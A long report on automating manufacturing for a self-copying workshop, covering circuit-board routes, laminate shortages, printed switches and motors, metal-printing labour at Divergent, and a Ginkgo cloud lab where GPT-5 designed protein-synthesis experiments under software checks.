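At 60 boards an hour, that is nearly two faulty ones every hour. A commercial plant can scrap the cheap ones. A workshop with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to repair even those, which would take a machine that could find the fault, remove a part without damaging the board and solder in another. Cameras find many bad joints, but a board with no visible fault may still not work.

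### Ordering, milling or printing a board

The easiest way to get a board is to upload a design to an online service. These services are cheap mainly because they combine small orders. JLCPCB's *JLC Technology Group Announces Public Listing* explains that the company puts several customers' boards on one large panel, which makes even a single board economical. Five small two-layer boards have often cost only a few dollars before shipping. JLCPCB's parent company had revenue of 10.2 billion yuan in 2025, according to the Shenzhen stock exchange (SZSE, 2026). An isolated workshop would lose the savings from combining orders because it would have no other customers to share a panel with.

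Some services now take orders from software as well as from people. SiliconANGLE's *CircuitHub raises $28M to scale electronics production in days rather than months* (2026) reports that CircuitHub, an American assembler, runs an automated plant of about 460 square metres that takes orders through a browser or an AI agent. The plant can handle dozens of designs at once, in quantities from one to 10,000. The customer does no manual work, but only because CircuitHub's staff and suppliers do it.

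A benchtop mill instead cuts narrow channels through the copper of a blank laminate, leaving the wiring between them, so it needs neither resist nor etching fluid. It can also drill the holes and cut the outline, but it cannot plate the holes, so the user has to connect the two sides of the board with wires or rivets. Simple mills cost hundreds of dollars and better ones several thousand. uFab, a cabinet-sized machine, also avoids chemical etching. Its inventor said on Altium's podcast *Chemical-Free PCB Production* that he started the project after the 2020 lockdowns, when he could not get boards into the country for his customers.

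Other machines print the wiring. Voltera's V-One, a desktop printer that came out in the mid-2010s, squeezes silver ink from a nozzle, dispenses solder paste and melts the paste on a heated bed. BotFactory's SV2 also prints insulating ink, which allows more than one layer of wiring, and has a head that places components. Desktop printers like these cost thousands of dollars. Nano Dimension's DragonFly, an industrial inkjet machine that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, builds up many layers from silver ink and liquid plastic. Printed silver conducts less well than solid copper, which is a particular drawback for motor controllers because they carry large currents.

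The American company Adom is planning a small laser-based line, InstaPCB, that would both make and assemble circuit boards. In its specification, lasers remove copper and drill holes, a plating step coats the holes, and probes test every connection before robots add the components. Drones would bring the components from a nearby distributor in about 40 minutes. Adom claims to be about 30 times faster than JLCPCB's express service, but by its own figures, 4 hours for InstaPCB and 24 to 48 hours for JLCPCB, it would be 6 to 12 times faster. The 4 hours is also still a target, since Adom's website lists the robotic factory under "Coming next".

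| Route | Copper layers | Finest lines | Turnaround |
|---|---|---|---|
| JLCPCB | 1–32 | About 0.13 mm on standard two-layer boards in 2024; now 0.076 mm on high-density boards | 1–5 days for the bare board, plus shipping; assembly from 1–3 days |
| Benchtop mill | 1–2 | About 0.2 mm | An hour or more, without plated holes |
| Desktop ink printer | Usually 1–2 | About 0.2 mm | A few hours |
| Adom (planned) | 1, 2, 4 or 6 | 0.08 mm | 4 hours, including assembly |

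For a motor controller, copper thickness matters more than line width. JLCPCB offers outer copper about 0.16 millimetres thick on two-layer boards, while Adom's line would offer 0.0175 millimetres. Mills can also cut fairly thick copper, so a mill may suit this job better than a more sophisticated printer.

If the planned line works, it would probably come the closest of these to producing boards without local labour. The US National Science Foundation is funding it as the electronics site in a network of programmable laboratories, and Adom (2026) expects to supply the other sites with custom electronics and robot controls. The line would still depend on the distributor's stock of components.

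### Glass cloth and other bought inputs

All these routes use materials from other industries. A conventional fabricator buys laminate and prepreg, which are made from glass cloth, resin and copper foil. It also buys resist, etching chemicals, mask ink, drill bits and metals for plating, including copper, tin, nickel and gold. The assembler buys solder, flux and every component. Milling avoids several of the chemicals but still needs laminate and sharp cutters. An ink printer replaces copper foil with silver ink, which is harder to make.

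Glass cloth has become the main bottleneck in making circuit boards. Factories draw molten glass into fine filaments, spin them into yarn and weave the yarn, and few companies do this at the required quality. In November 2026 the Global Electronics Association issued an alert, *Growing Shortages Across the PCB Supply Chain* (2026). Evertiq's *PCB shortage could rival 2021 chip crisis, industry association warns* (2026) reports that board makers shipped only 13.3% more over the year to September, although their orders grew by 56.1%. A typical board has about 12 layers, but boards for AI servers are moving to 40–60, and each extra layer needs more glass and copper. The association expects no meaningful relief before mid-2028.

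The shortage has spread to ordinary boards because they compete with AI hardware for glass cloth, foil and press capacity. In Evertiq's *PCB, copper & laminate supply update* (2026), an executive at the board supplier Confidee says FR-4 laminate and prepreg cost 3.5 to 4.5 times what they did in January 2025. Laminate prices kept rising in November even as copper fell 13% in three weeks. Drill bit prices rose more than 50% between late 2025 and the third quarter of 2026.

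This has affected online services too. In June, JLCPCB's *Notice Regarding Recent PCB Pricing and Capacity Allocation Measures* (2026) announced price rises, surcharges on large orders and possible rationing. By early August, JLCPCB (2026) had dropped the surcharges on boards with up to four layers because supplies had eased. But at the end of that month, a leading Chinese laminate maker raised its FR-4 prices by 10%, according to Wang's *Kingboard Laminates raises prices again as CCL shortages deepen* (2026).

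New board plants cannot solve the problem, since they need the same materials, and suppliers of those materials are expanding slowly. The Japanese company Nittobo plans to make 3.6 times as much of a special glass cloth by fiscal 2029 as in fiscal 2025, according to *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan* (Li, 2026). That cloth goes into chip packages, not ordinary boards. A new copper foil plant in Malaysia will not start production until 2031.

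A small workshop is less exposed than these figures suggest, because it needs little laminate. A square metre makes about 200 motor-control boards of 5 by 8 centimetres, after waste. Fifty square metres would be enough for 10,000 boards and would weigh less than 200 kilograms. Laminate also keeps for years, although prepreg, resist film and solder paste do not. The workshop could even replace the glass with paper soaked in resin, which manufacturers have long used for cheap, simple boards. It would then need paper and resin, but no glass furnace or loom.

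### One part in a hundred

A stock of laminate does not help much with the components. Consider a board that controls one motor and carries 100 components, somewhat more than the average of about 66 on the boards CircuitHub has assembled. An illustrative parts list could look like this:

| Part | Number |
|---|---|
| Bare board | 1 |
| Capacitors | 42 |
| Resistors | 38 |
| Inductor | 1 |
| Power transistors | 6 |
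| Microcontroller, driver chip and voltage regulator | 3 |
| Diodes and indicator lights | 4 |
| Connectors | 6 |
| Total | 101 |

A workshop that makes the bare board supplies one part out of 101, or about 1% by count. If the board weighs 14 grams and the components weigh 21, the board is 40% of the total mass. Both figures include the laminate, which the workshop buys and which makes up nearly all of the board's 14 grams.

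If the workshop also learned to make the capacitors, resistors and inductor, it would supply 82 of the 101 parts, or 81%. The board would still not work without the 13 semiconductor parts, which have to be made in a chip factory. They include the microcontroller, which runs the program, and the six transistors that switch current through the motor.

A pick-and-place machine would add to the workshop's parts list, since it has its own motors, cameras, vacuum valves and circuit boards. For very small runs, general-purpose robot arms already used for other jobs might be better, even if they place parts much more slowly.

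### Printed switches without semiconductors

Researchers at MIT have found a way to print simple switches without a chip factory. Cañada and Velásquez-García (2024), in *Semiconductor-free, monolithically 3D-printed logic gates and resettable fuses*, used an ordinary 3D-printing method and a biodegradable plastic filled with copper particles. A thin line of this material conducts current easily when cool. A larger current heats the line, and its resistance rises sharply. The researchers think this happens because the plastic expands and pulls the copper particles apart. When the line cools, its resistance returns to its original value.

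This makes a fuse that resets itself. To make a switch, the team printed two crossing paths, so that a voltage on one controls the resistance of the other. They combined these switches into NOT, AND and OR logic gates. According to MIT (2024), the university's account of the work, the switches showed no deterioration after 4,000 cycles. The researchers suggest using them for simple jobs such as turning a motor on and off.

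These printed switches are very far from matching a processor. Each is at least a few hundred micrometres across, while the smallest features in modern chips measure a few nanometres. Hackaday (2025) points out that switching takes seconds. It also uses a lot of power because it works by heating. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors and ran at up to 740,000 clock cycles a second. If a printed switch took two seconds and each cycle needed ten switches to act in turn, one second of the 4004's work would take 171 days.

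Power loss may be a bigger obstacle than speed. A reader of the Hackaday article calculated from the paper's figures that a switch takes more power to operate than it can pass on to the next one. If so, signals would fade after a few gates, and a large circuit would not work even slowly without some other device to amplify them. The printed gates show that the logic works in plastic, but a processor needs thousands of gates that can drive one another.

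A workshop that can wind coils might do better with relays, in which an electromagnet moves a metal contact. Relays switch in milliseconds and can control far more power than they consume. In 1941 the German engineer Konrad Zuse completed a working computer with more than 2,000 of them. A relay computer would be much too slow to run a modern motor controller, which switches its transistors thousands of times a second, but it could start and stop machines in a fixed order.

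One advantage of the printed switches for a self-copying workshop is that a single machine can make them along with other parts. Cañada Pérez-Sala's doctoral thesis, *Additive Manufacturing of Electrical Machines and Electronic Devices*, describes a modified desktop printer, built from less than $4,000 in parts, that produced both the logic gates and a motor. The copper-filled plastic is a commercial product. The MIT team also tried plastics containing carbon, carbon nanotubes and graphene, but none could replace it.

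## Printing metal parts and motors

Metal makes up most of the weight of a robot or machine tool, and plastic parts like those in a RepRap printer cannot replace it. The most common way to print metal is laser powder-bed fusion, in which a laser melts thin layers of powder one after another to form a solid part. It needs no moulds, so a small workshop could make hundreds of different parts on one printer. But printing is only one of about ten steps in making a part, and people do much of the work in the others.

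### From steel to finished part

Printing a 10-kilogram steel housing for a robot's gearbox starts with steel powder. The powder maker atomises ordinary steel by melting it and pouring it through a nozzle, where jets of argon or nitrogen break the stream into droplets that freeze into tiny balls as they fall. Sieves then pick out grains of about 15 to 45 micrometres. Coarser grains don't spread in thin layers and finer ones clump, so the powder maker has to remelt a good part of each batch or sell it for other uses.

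A technician bolts a thick steel plate into the printer's chamber and fills the powder supply. The machine flushes out the air with nitrogen or argon, because hot metal reacts with oxygen. A blade spreads a layer of powder about 0.04 millimetres thick, and moving mirrors steer the laser over the areas that will be solid. The plate then sinks by the thickness of one layer, and the blade spreads the next. A housing 20 centimetres tall takes 5,000 layers. A stream of gas carries soot and spatter away from the beam, but some settles on the laser's window, which a technician has to clean between prints.

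After printing, the housing sits under loose powder, which a technician brushes, shakes and vacuums off, then sieves for reuse. The metal is under stress because each layer shrank as it cooled on top of colder metal. Cutting the housing from the plate now could bend the housing, so both first spend several hours in a furnace. A bandsaw then cuts the housing free, or a machine does so by eroding the metal with sparks from a thin wire.

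Somebody still has to remove the housing's supports, which are struts that the printer builds under overhanging surfaces to hold them in place and carry heat away. Parts that must survive millions of load cycles also go through hot isostatic pressing, in which very hot gas at about 1,000 atmospheres squeezes internal pores shut. A gearbox housing usually doesn't need this.

Printed surfaces are rough and accurate only to about 0.1 millimetres, while bearing seats must be accurate to about 0.01 millimetres. A milling machine therefore has to cut the seats and the threaded holes. A probe or scanner then checks the dimensions, and X-rays can reveal cracks and pores in critical parts.

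| Step | Automation | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Atomising and sieving | Ordinary use, at the powder maker | Load and clean the furnace, change nozzles |
| Loading plate and powder | Showcase plants only | Most of it elsewhere |
| Filling with inert gas | Ordinary use | Replace gas bottles and filters |
| Melting | Ordinary use, for days at a time | Clean the window, deal with failed prints |
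| Removing powder | Showcase plants only | Brush, shake and vacuum |
| Stress relief | Ordinary use | Load and unload the furnace |
| Cutting from the plate | Ordinary use | Clamp the plate, catch the part |
| Removing supports | Manual | Nearly all of it |
| Hot isostatic pressing | Ordinary use, often at an outside firm | Load, unload and ship |
| Machining | Ordinary use | Clamp and align each new kind of part |
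| Inspection | Showcase plants only | Handle parts, judge doubtful ones |

### How long ten kilograms takes

The melting rate depends on the spacing between laser lines, the thickness of a layer and the speed of the beam. Typical settings for one laser on steel are 0.1 millimetres, 0.04 millimetres and 1,000 millimetres per second:

0.1 × 0.04 × 1,000 = 4 cubic millimetres per second, or 14.4 cubic centimetres per hour

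Steel weighs about 7.9 grams per cubic centimetre, so the housing contains 1,266 cubic centimetres of metal. Melting it takes 88 hours. If the blade needs ten seconds for each of the 5,000 layers, spreading the powder adds 14 hours, for a total of 102 hours. With four lasers, the melting time falls to 22 hours but the spreading time stays the same, so the print takes 36 hours.

Milling is much faster than laser printing. Cutting steel takes about 2.5 joules per cubic millimetre, while a 250-watt laser at these settings uses about 60, partly because the beam remelts metal next to each line and much of the heat drains into the part below. A small mill with one kilowatt at the cutter can remove 1,440 cubic centimetres an hour, 100 times the single laser's rate. Cutting the housing from a 30-kilogram block means removing 20 kilograms, which takes less than two hours, though finishing cuts and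 repeated clamping might stretch the job to a day. At these rates, one laser would be faster only if the mill had to remove about a tonne of steel.

Printing makes more sense for shapes that a cutter cannot reach, such as curved cooling channels, and for light, hollow parts, where milling would turn most of an expensive block into chips. A workshop meant mainly to copy its own machines would have few such parts, and many of them could be redesigned for milling.

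The printer can run alone for a long time, but the finishing steps interrupt its unattended operation. For the housing, a person has to step in about eight times: to load the plate, remove powder, fill the furnace, saw the part off, remove supports, inspect it and perhaps clamp it twice in the mill. If a four-laser printer makes one housing every 36 hours, that is an intervention about every four and a half hours on average. Printing several parts on one plate spreads the loading and furnace work over all of them, but each part still needs its own supports removed and surfaces machined.

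Producers rarely publish their scrap rates. A long print is vulnerable because one badly spread layer can ruin everything above it. If this happens in one layer out of 100,000, about 5% of 5,000-layer prints fail, and some of these fail only after days of printing.

The machines are also expensive. In June 2026 Beehive Industries, an American maker of jet engines, placed a $50 million order with the German manufacturer EOS (Kremenetsky, 2026, *Largest Publicly Announced, Single Order in EOS History*). The order was for 30 printers (Schwaar, 2026, *Divergent Bets Big on Defense with Massive New Printer*), or about $1.7 million each if the price covers nothing else. Spread over 40,000 hours of printing, that is about $42 an hour, so a 36-hour print would cost $1,500 before powder, gas and finishing.

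### Wire and glue instead of a powder bed

Some printers melt wire with an electric arc, a laser or an electron beam. A welding robot can lay down a few kilograms of steel an hour, so it could build up the housing within a working day. The beads of metal are several millimetres wide, so a mill has to finish nearly every surface that matters. Drawing wire is simpler than atomising powder, and nobody has to sieve wire or clean it out of the finished part. For a workshop that makes its own feedstock, a wire-fed printer and a mill would probably be better than a powder-bed machine.

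Binder jetting also uses powder, but a print head glues the grains together instead of melting them. A furnace then burns off the glue and fuses the metal. Printing is fast and needs no laser, and loose powder supports the overhangs. The part shrinks by 15–20% in each direction in the furnace, and thick parts like the housing may warp or crack. The process works best for large numbers of small parts, where the manufacturer can adjust the design until the parts shrink to the right size.

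### What the staff do at Divergent

Divergent, a company near Los Angeles, has one of the most automated systems for making metal structures. Its software designs a structure, its printers make the sections and its robots glue them together. Kevin Czinger and his son Lukas founded the company in 2014 and began with car parts. Military and aerospace contracts now bring in 80% of its income, according to the Long Beach Post's *Weapons builder to open missile frame factory in Long Beach*.

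The assembly cell is the most unusual part because it doesn't use fixtures, the frames that car makers normally build for each model to hold parts in place. Instead, robots use laser tracking to position the printed sections of a sports car and adhesive to join them, as ASME's *3D Printing Meets High Performance in Czinger Hypercars* describes. Wohlers Associates' *Additive Manufacturing and Artificial Intelligence Combine for an Automated Solution* notes that the system can switch between car models easily because there are no fixtures to replace. In Reim's *Startup Develops Factory To Print And Glue Together Thousands Of Drones*, Divergent said its 23 robot arms could assemble structures faster than it could print the parts.

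The company has since built a larger printer, the Monolith One, with a build space of 700 × 700 × 835 millimetres (TCT Magazine, *Divergent unveils large format metal 3D printer with twelve 2kW lasers*). Divergent (2026) lists several features that reduce manual work, including a closed loop that recovers and recirculates powder, exchangeable build modules and a strong gas flow that means the window needs cleaning less often. The company also claims about twice the throughput of existing printers, but Schwaar points out that it did not name the printers, materials or settings used in the comparison.

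Job advertisements are a better guide to how much of the work is automatic. The duties in Divergent's *Additive Machine Technician (multiple shifts)* include setting up and maintaining the printers, handling and sieving powder, removing powder from parts, heat treatment, sawing and abrasive blasting. Divergent's *Support Removal Technician (multiple shifts)* offers $21 to $32 an hour for removing supports from aluminium parts with chisels, hammers, grinders and sanders. Divergent's *General Post Processing* (2024) adds running the ovens that cure the adhesive and tracking parts sent out for heat treatment.

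People also work alongside the robots. Divergent's *Robotics Technician* describes a technician who looks after cells for assembly, scanning and anodising, which gives aluminium a protective oxide layer. The technician also masks and cleans parts, prepares surfaces for glue, does light assembly, drives a forklift and fixes basic faults. A person must prepare a section and bring it to the cell before a robot can place it accurately.

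The factory does not run lights-out, meaning with nobody on the floor for a shift or longer. The shifts in Divergent's *Additive Manufacturing Technician (multiple shifts)* (2026) run from 5 am to 3:30 am, seven days a week, leaving a 90-minute gap each day. A print can continue through the gap, but the company evidently wants staff nearby almost around the clock.

A machine might be able to do these jobs even though employers advertise for people to do them. Supports differ from one design to the next, so a person with a chisel at $21 an hour may be cheaper than a robot that has to learn each shape. The same work would cost much more in a workshop without people, which would have to build and maintain that robot.

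Divergent's expansion plans suggest more output per worker, but also many more workers. The company began 2026 with more than 500 employees, according to the Long Beach Post. A second factory, in Long Beach, is to have 64 Monolith One printers and about 1,000 jobs, or 16 per printer, although many will be in assembly and offices. Divergent expects the expansion to raise its annual output eightfold. If its staff triples, output per worker will be about 2.7 times its previous level.

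Other metal-printing companies rely on people too. A technician at Freeform, an American company that develops its own metal printers, handles powder, cuts parts free, removes supports, finishes surfaces and inspects the parts. VulcanForms, which grew out of research at MIT, expects to create more than 1,000 jobs at a new plant in Massachusetts, according to MIT News' *Devens 3D printing manufacturer building a new factory*.

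### Could a metal printer print a metal printer?

A metal printer could make much of its own structure, though not in one piece. The Monolith One is 6.5 metres wide and 8.2 metres tall, but the largest object it can print is 0.7 metres wide and less than a metre tall. It would have to print its frame in many sections, which somebody would have to machine and join.

| Part of the printer | What a metal printer can make |
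|---|---|
| Frame, chamber, gas ducts, brackets | All of it, in sections |
| Guide rails and screws for precise movement | Rough blanks, which then need hardening and grinding |
| Motors | Housings, shafts and iron cores, but not insulated coils or strong magnets |
| Lasers | Housings and cooling blocks, but not the diodes that produce the light or the glass fibre that amplifies it |
| Mirrors, lenses and window | Mounts, but not the polished and coated surfaces |
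| Seals, hoses and filters | Metal fittings only |
| Sensors, circuit boards and cables | Metal cases and connector shells |

The frame and chamber probably account for most of the printer's weight, so it could make most of its own mass and still lack every part that produces, steers or controls the beam. The optics are especially hard to replace because a lens or window must be clear, smooth to within a fraction of a wavelength of light, and coated with a material that survives a powerful laser. Even a slightly dirty window absorbs energy, heats up and distorts the beam.

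Printing speed is another limit. A single laser melting 14.4 cubic centimetres of steel an hour produces about 114 grams an hour, so a one-tonne printer would need a year of non-stop melting to print its own weight. More lasers would shorten this, but would also add parts that the printer cannot make. A workshop would do better to cut and weld the frame from steel plate and save the printer for complicated parts.

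People also have to assemble the printers, and Divergent employs technicians to help assemble and test them. According to its job advertisement *Supervisor, Manufacturing Development Operations*, the team builds and tests everything from components to the full system, sometimes with limited or basic documentation. A second factory could not get the team's tacit knowledge from a set of drawings. The Monolith One is a new design, though, and the documentation will presumably improve as the company builds dozens more.

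Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, has proposed a printer that would melt metal with an electron beam instead of a laser and its optics. The beam would come from a high-power vacuum tube, which needs metal and an airtight enclosure but no semiconductor. Coils can steer the beam, so the printer needs no mirrors. It does need a vacuum, which is already present on the Moon but which a workshop on Earth would have to maintain with pumps and seals.

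In *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting*, Ellery wrote that a RepRap-like printer would have to print metal parts, motors, electronics and a power source before it could copy itself from feedstock. He suggested using vacuum tubes instead of chips for the electronics. In 2017 he expected a working prototype within six years for $12–15 million. No such machine exists, but he reported that the project had failed to attract investors, so the missed date is weak evidence against the idea.

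### Attempts to print a motor

Ellery's group has focused on motors because printers, mills, lathes and robot arms all consist largely of motors, moving parts and controls. A simple electric motor has permanent magnets, a core that magnetises and demagnetises easily, and coils of insulated copper. Printed cores and magnets work moderately well, but the coils have been the main problem.

The group once used laser powder-bed fusion. Elaskri and Ellery (2020), in *3D Printed Electric Motors as a Step Towards Self-Replicating Machines*, describe two electromagnet cores that a college printed for them from maraging steel, a very strong alloy common in tools. With 350 turns of copper wire around each core, the magnetic field at the surface was 3.1 gauss, compared with 41 for soft iron. The coils also heated up within seconds. The poor result was probably due more to the alloy than to the printing,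 since maraging steel is a bad material for a motor core however it is shaped. Laser powder-bed printers can also use silicon steel, the normal material for motor cores.

The group then tried a plastic filament filled with iron powder, which an ordinary desktop printer can use. For the coils, it tried a similar filament filled with copper. At only 3.4 volts and 0.2 amps, the printed track developed hot spots, and the 12 volts the motor needs would have melted the plastic. The group eventually cut its coils from copper foil with a hobby cutting machine.

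*Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors* (Ellery, Elaskri and colleagues, 2025) describes an electric motor with a plastic bracket, shaft, bearings and bolts, and a rotor of iron-filled plastic. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee printed its magnets from rare-earth powder and nylon. The motor levelled off at 700 revolutions per minute with a torque of 0.1–0.2 newton-metres, but it was running without a load, so that torque may reflect internal friction more than any ability to do useful work. The team considers the motor too weak for practical use.

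The weakness follows from the basic formula for a motor, in which torque per amp is proportional to the number of turns in the coil:

torque = turns × magnetic field × coil area × current

Narrow strips of foil tore during winding, so the team used strips five millimetres wide and could fit only 17 turns on each pole. One of its earlier rotors had 95 turns of ordinary wire. With the same field, area and current, 17 turns produce less than a fifth of the torque that 95 turns do.

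Ellery and colleagues took apart a commercial motor and built a version with the same wire and number of turns, but with a printed core and printed magnets, to separate the effect of the coils from that of the other parts. This version reached 54% of the commercial motor's speed. A third motor, with the printed core but the original magnets, ran faster than the commercial one. This suggests that the printed core is good enough for light work and that the printed magnets reduce performance somewhat. But speed alone does not show how much power the motors could deliver.

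Elaskri and Ellery loosely call the motor with foil coils fully printed, but they mention copper tape from an electronics shop and brushes made of ordinary copper wire. People insulated the foil, wound it round the rotor, attached the contacts and assembled the motor. *3D Printing Mechatronics Components for Reconfigurable Robotics* (Sankar et al., 2024) describes the group's later work on a module that would combine a motor, a coupling and a control circuit.

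The MIT team behind the printed logic gates got closer to making everything on one machine. They added four different extruders to a commercial printer so that it could handle filaments, pellets and conductive ink. In *Fully 3D-Printed Electric Motor Manufactured via Multi-Modal, Multi-Material Extrusion* (Cañada, Bigelow and Velásquez-García, 2026), they used it to print the coils, magnets and springs of a linear motor from five materials. A linear motor moves back and forth instead of turning. This one moved at most 318 micrometres, about the thickness of three sheets of paper, and it moved that far only at its natural frequency of 41.6 cycles per second. It could suit a small valve or vibrating feeder, but not the joint of a robot arm.

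Printing the motor took about three hours and 50 cents' worth of material, according to MIT News' *3D-printing platform rapidly produces complex electric machines*. Cañada and colleagues report that they still had to assemble the printed components and magnetise the magnets, although the article says the platform could print electric machines "in a single step". Magnetising takes a short, strong pulse of current through a coil, which a workshop could automate fairly easily. MIT News lists a rotating motor among the team's next goals.

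A group at Georgia Tech has printed rotating motors with coils of silver ink. *From Printed Stators to Fully 3D-Printed Motors and Robots*, an account by NovaCentrix, the company that sells the ink, reports a peak efficiency of 28.2%, which is 3.7 times the best earlier figure for printed motors, and a torque of 7.62 newton-millimetres per amp, about 5 times the earlier best. The motors drove a fan, a water pump, a small boat and a walking robot. The magnets were not printed, and the sensing circuits contain ordinary electronic components.

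These motors work, but they are still weak. Holding one kilogram at the end of a 30-centimetre arm takes about 2.9 newton-metres of torque. If the Georgia Tech motor could carry 5 amps, it would produce 0.038 newton-metres, so the arm would need gears with a ratio of at least 77 to 1. At 28.2% efficiency, the motor would also turn more than 70% of its electricity into heat, inside a structure made largely of plastic. Good commercial motors of a similar size waste perhaps a fifth of their electricity.

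The October 2025 preprint *3D Printed Control and Actuation for Distributed Manufacturing and Self-Replication* reports better results from an open-source plastic printer. The printed solenoids, which are coils that pull a metal plunger, matched conventional ones, at 108 microjoules compared with 99. The printer also made a small brushed motor, memory elements and control elements.

However, a workshop has no reason to print its coils. Machines have wound motors from copper wire for decades, and Ellery and colleagues used a modified miniature lathe to wind some of their own test coils automatically. They suggest drawing the wire on site and coating it with insulation. This would require a wire-drawing machine, hard dies and a coil winder, but it would remove the main cause of the printed motor's poor performance. The workshop would still need copper and strong magnets from outside. It would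 also need a robot that could fit a rotor into its bearings and set the brushes, which people did by hand in Ottawa.

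## Cloud laboratories

A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory whose customers order experiments and read the results remotely through software. Handling is easier to automate in a laboratory that tests liquids than in a metal-printing plant, where people do much of the handling between machines, partly because every part has a different shape. Nearly all of the laboratory's samples fit into the wells of a standard plastic plate, which robots can carry from one instrument to the next.

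LabCritics' *Ginkgo Bioworks Takes a Step Closer to Experiments-as-a-Service with AI Integration* lists Emerald Cloud Lab and Strateos as earlier companies that sold experiments as a service. A newer example is the Boston laboratory of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, which connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to its robots and had the model design experiments for six months.

### From an order to a result

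*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes a laboratory built from carts. Each cart holds one instrument, such as a liquid dispenser, an incubator or a plate reader, and a robot arm that lifts plates on and off the instrument. A track carries plates between the carts. The carts share standard hardware, so staff can add or rearrange them without redesigning the laboratory.

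A customer describes an experiment in a web browser, and an AI agent judges whether the laboratory can do it and estimates the price. An accepted order becomes a protocol that specifies every instrument step and every transfer between carts. A scheduler then fits the protocol around other customers' work, at times when the right instruments are free. Staff load the plates and reagents. The arms and track move the plates, the instruments fill, incubate and measure them, and the software returns the data.

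A crowded schedule can affect results. The GPT-5 experiments normally incubated for 20 hours, but some stayed in the incubator for up to 30 when the laboratory was busy.

AI models can also propose experiments that look sensible but that the equipment cannot run. Ginkgo's programmers therefore wrote rules about the plate layout, the required controls, the reagents in stock and the volumes that the dispensers could handle. Software rejected any design that broke a rule, so the team asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as it needed. GPT-5 produced a file listing the contents of each well, and Ginkgo's software turned the file into instructions for the machines, so GPT-5 never controlled an arm or a dispenser itself.

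### Six rounds of protein recipes

The February 2026 study was about cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and other ingredients instead of in living cells. The test protein glows green, so a plate reader can estimate the yield from its brightness. GPT-5's task was to make the protein more cheaply than Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford University, which held the record at $698 per gram.

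Each plate had 384 wells, and each well held 20 microlitres, less than half a drop. GPT-5 designed 78 recipes per plate, and the laboratory tested each in four wells. The remaining wells held reference samples and controls. According to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, the model took about an hour to analyse new data and propose the next experiments.

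| Round | Plates | Different recipes | What people changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | Adjusted stock solutions to make dispensing more accurate |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Asked GPT-5 to rank the new reagents it wanted |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Began supplying those reagents |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Improved the DNA and cell extract; gave GPT-5 internet access, data tools and Jewett's paper |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | No major change |
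| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Scored designs against criteria written by experts |

The cheapest recipe cost $422 per gram, 40% less than Jewett's, and its yield was 27% higher. The cost depends on both the price of the mixture and the yield:

cost per gram = cost per litre of mixture ÷ grams of protein per litre

Jewett's mixture cost $1,676 per litre and yielded about 2.4 grams of protein, while the new one cost about $1,283 and yielded 3.04 grams. Most of the saving per litre came from using less cell extract and DNA, which made up more than 90% of the cost of Jewett's mixture. GPT-5 did not choose these reductions, because Ginkgo's standard protocol put the same reduced amounts into every well. The cheaper reagents account for only about a sixth of the saving per litre. GPT-5 probably contributed more by finding recipes that yielded more protein from less extract, though Ginkgo's improvements to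 the extract and DNA also helped.

The $422 figure also rests on manual experiments. After the robots had screened recipes in 384-well plates, people re-tested the most promising ones by hand in 2-millilitre tubes, where the mixture gets more oxygen. Jewett's laboratory had used the same kind of tube, so the comparison with his result was fair. But in the 384-well plates, the cheapest recipe yielded only 0.29 grams per litre, or about $4,400 per gram. Another recipe yielded 0.72 grams per litre in those plates, or about $1,800 per gram, although repeat measurements varied widely. That yield is almost three times the estimated yield of Jewett's recipe in the same format, so the robots were useful for finding good recipes.

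The number of recipes also needs some correction. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives more than 36,000 recipes on 580 plates, and Smith and colleagues repeat these figures in their discussion. In their results, however, they count 29,527 different recipes on 480 plates. The larger figures are both about a fifth higher, so they may include some 100 plates from outside the six rounds, such as trial runs or plates whose data never went back to GPT-5. The safer total is 29,527, although Smith and colleagues don't explain the difference in the main text, and their counts for the separate rounds add up to only 28,008. Each plate held 78 recipes in four wells each, which makes about 150,000 reactions on 480 plates. That many plates had room for about 37,400 different recipes, so some recipes must have appeared on more than one plate.

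It is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to GPT-5. The biggest jump came in round 4, when the team changed the model's tools, its reading material and the biological ingredients all at once. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Jewett called the new recipe "broadly similar" to his own. However, GPT-5 had suggested the main ingredient swap behind Jewett's savings before it saw his paper.

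### The work people did

Smith and colleagues write that people mainly prepared, loaded and unloaded reagents and consumables. Their list of contributions shows how many people this took:

| Work | People at Ginkgo |
|---|---|
| Making the DNA template | 7 |
| Preparing cell extract | 8 |
| Mixing stock solutions | 5 |
| Loading, unloading and manual experiments | 8 |
| Monitoring the laboratory remotely | 6 |
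| Software support during experiments | 5 |

One person did two of these jobs, so the table covers 38 people, 27 of whom handled materials. Few of them could have worked on the study full-time. Reshma Shetty, Ginkgo's chief operating officer, was one of the eight who did the loading and manual experiments. Two of the 38 also wrote the protocols for the robots, and people from both companies chose the problem and set the limits GPT-5 had to work within.

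Some of the manual work depended on experience. In the first round, yields from wells with the same recipe sometimes varied by more than 40%. GPT-5 flagged the variation in its notes. Ginkgo's staff tested stock solutions by hand and changed those that dispensed badly or formed solids, and the median variation then fell to 17%. OpenAI acknowledges that such practical details "need experienced operators".

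People also handled the purchasing. GPT-5 suggested more than 20 additional reagents, and the staff bought those they could find. Most of the enzymes it proposed were not for sale, so the team left them out. Ginkgo could perhaps have made some of them, since its main expertise is engineering microbes, but each would have been a separate project.

The checks on GPT-5's designs worked well. After running the 480 plates, the team found serious design errors in only two. In one, GPT-5 included too many reagents, which overfilled the wells. This is apparently the incident that OpenAI's Joy Jiao described to Scientific American, in which the model set the amount of water to a negative number. In the other, a unit conversion error left every well containing only two sugars. Ginkgo's programmers added a rule against overfilling, but the second error shows that a design can satisfy the equipment's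 limits and still be useless.

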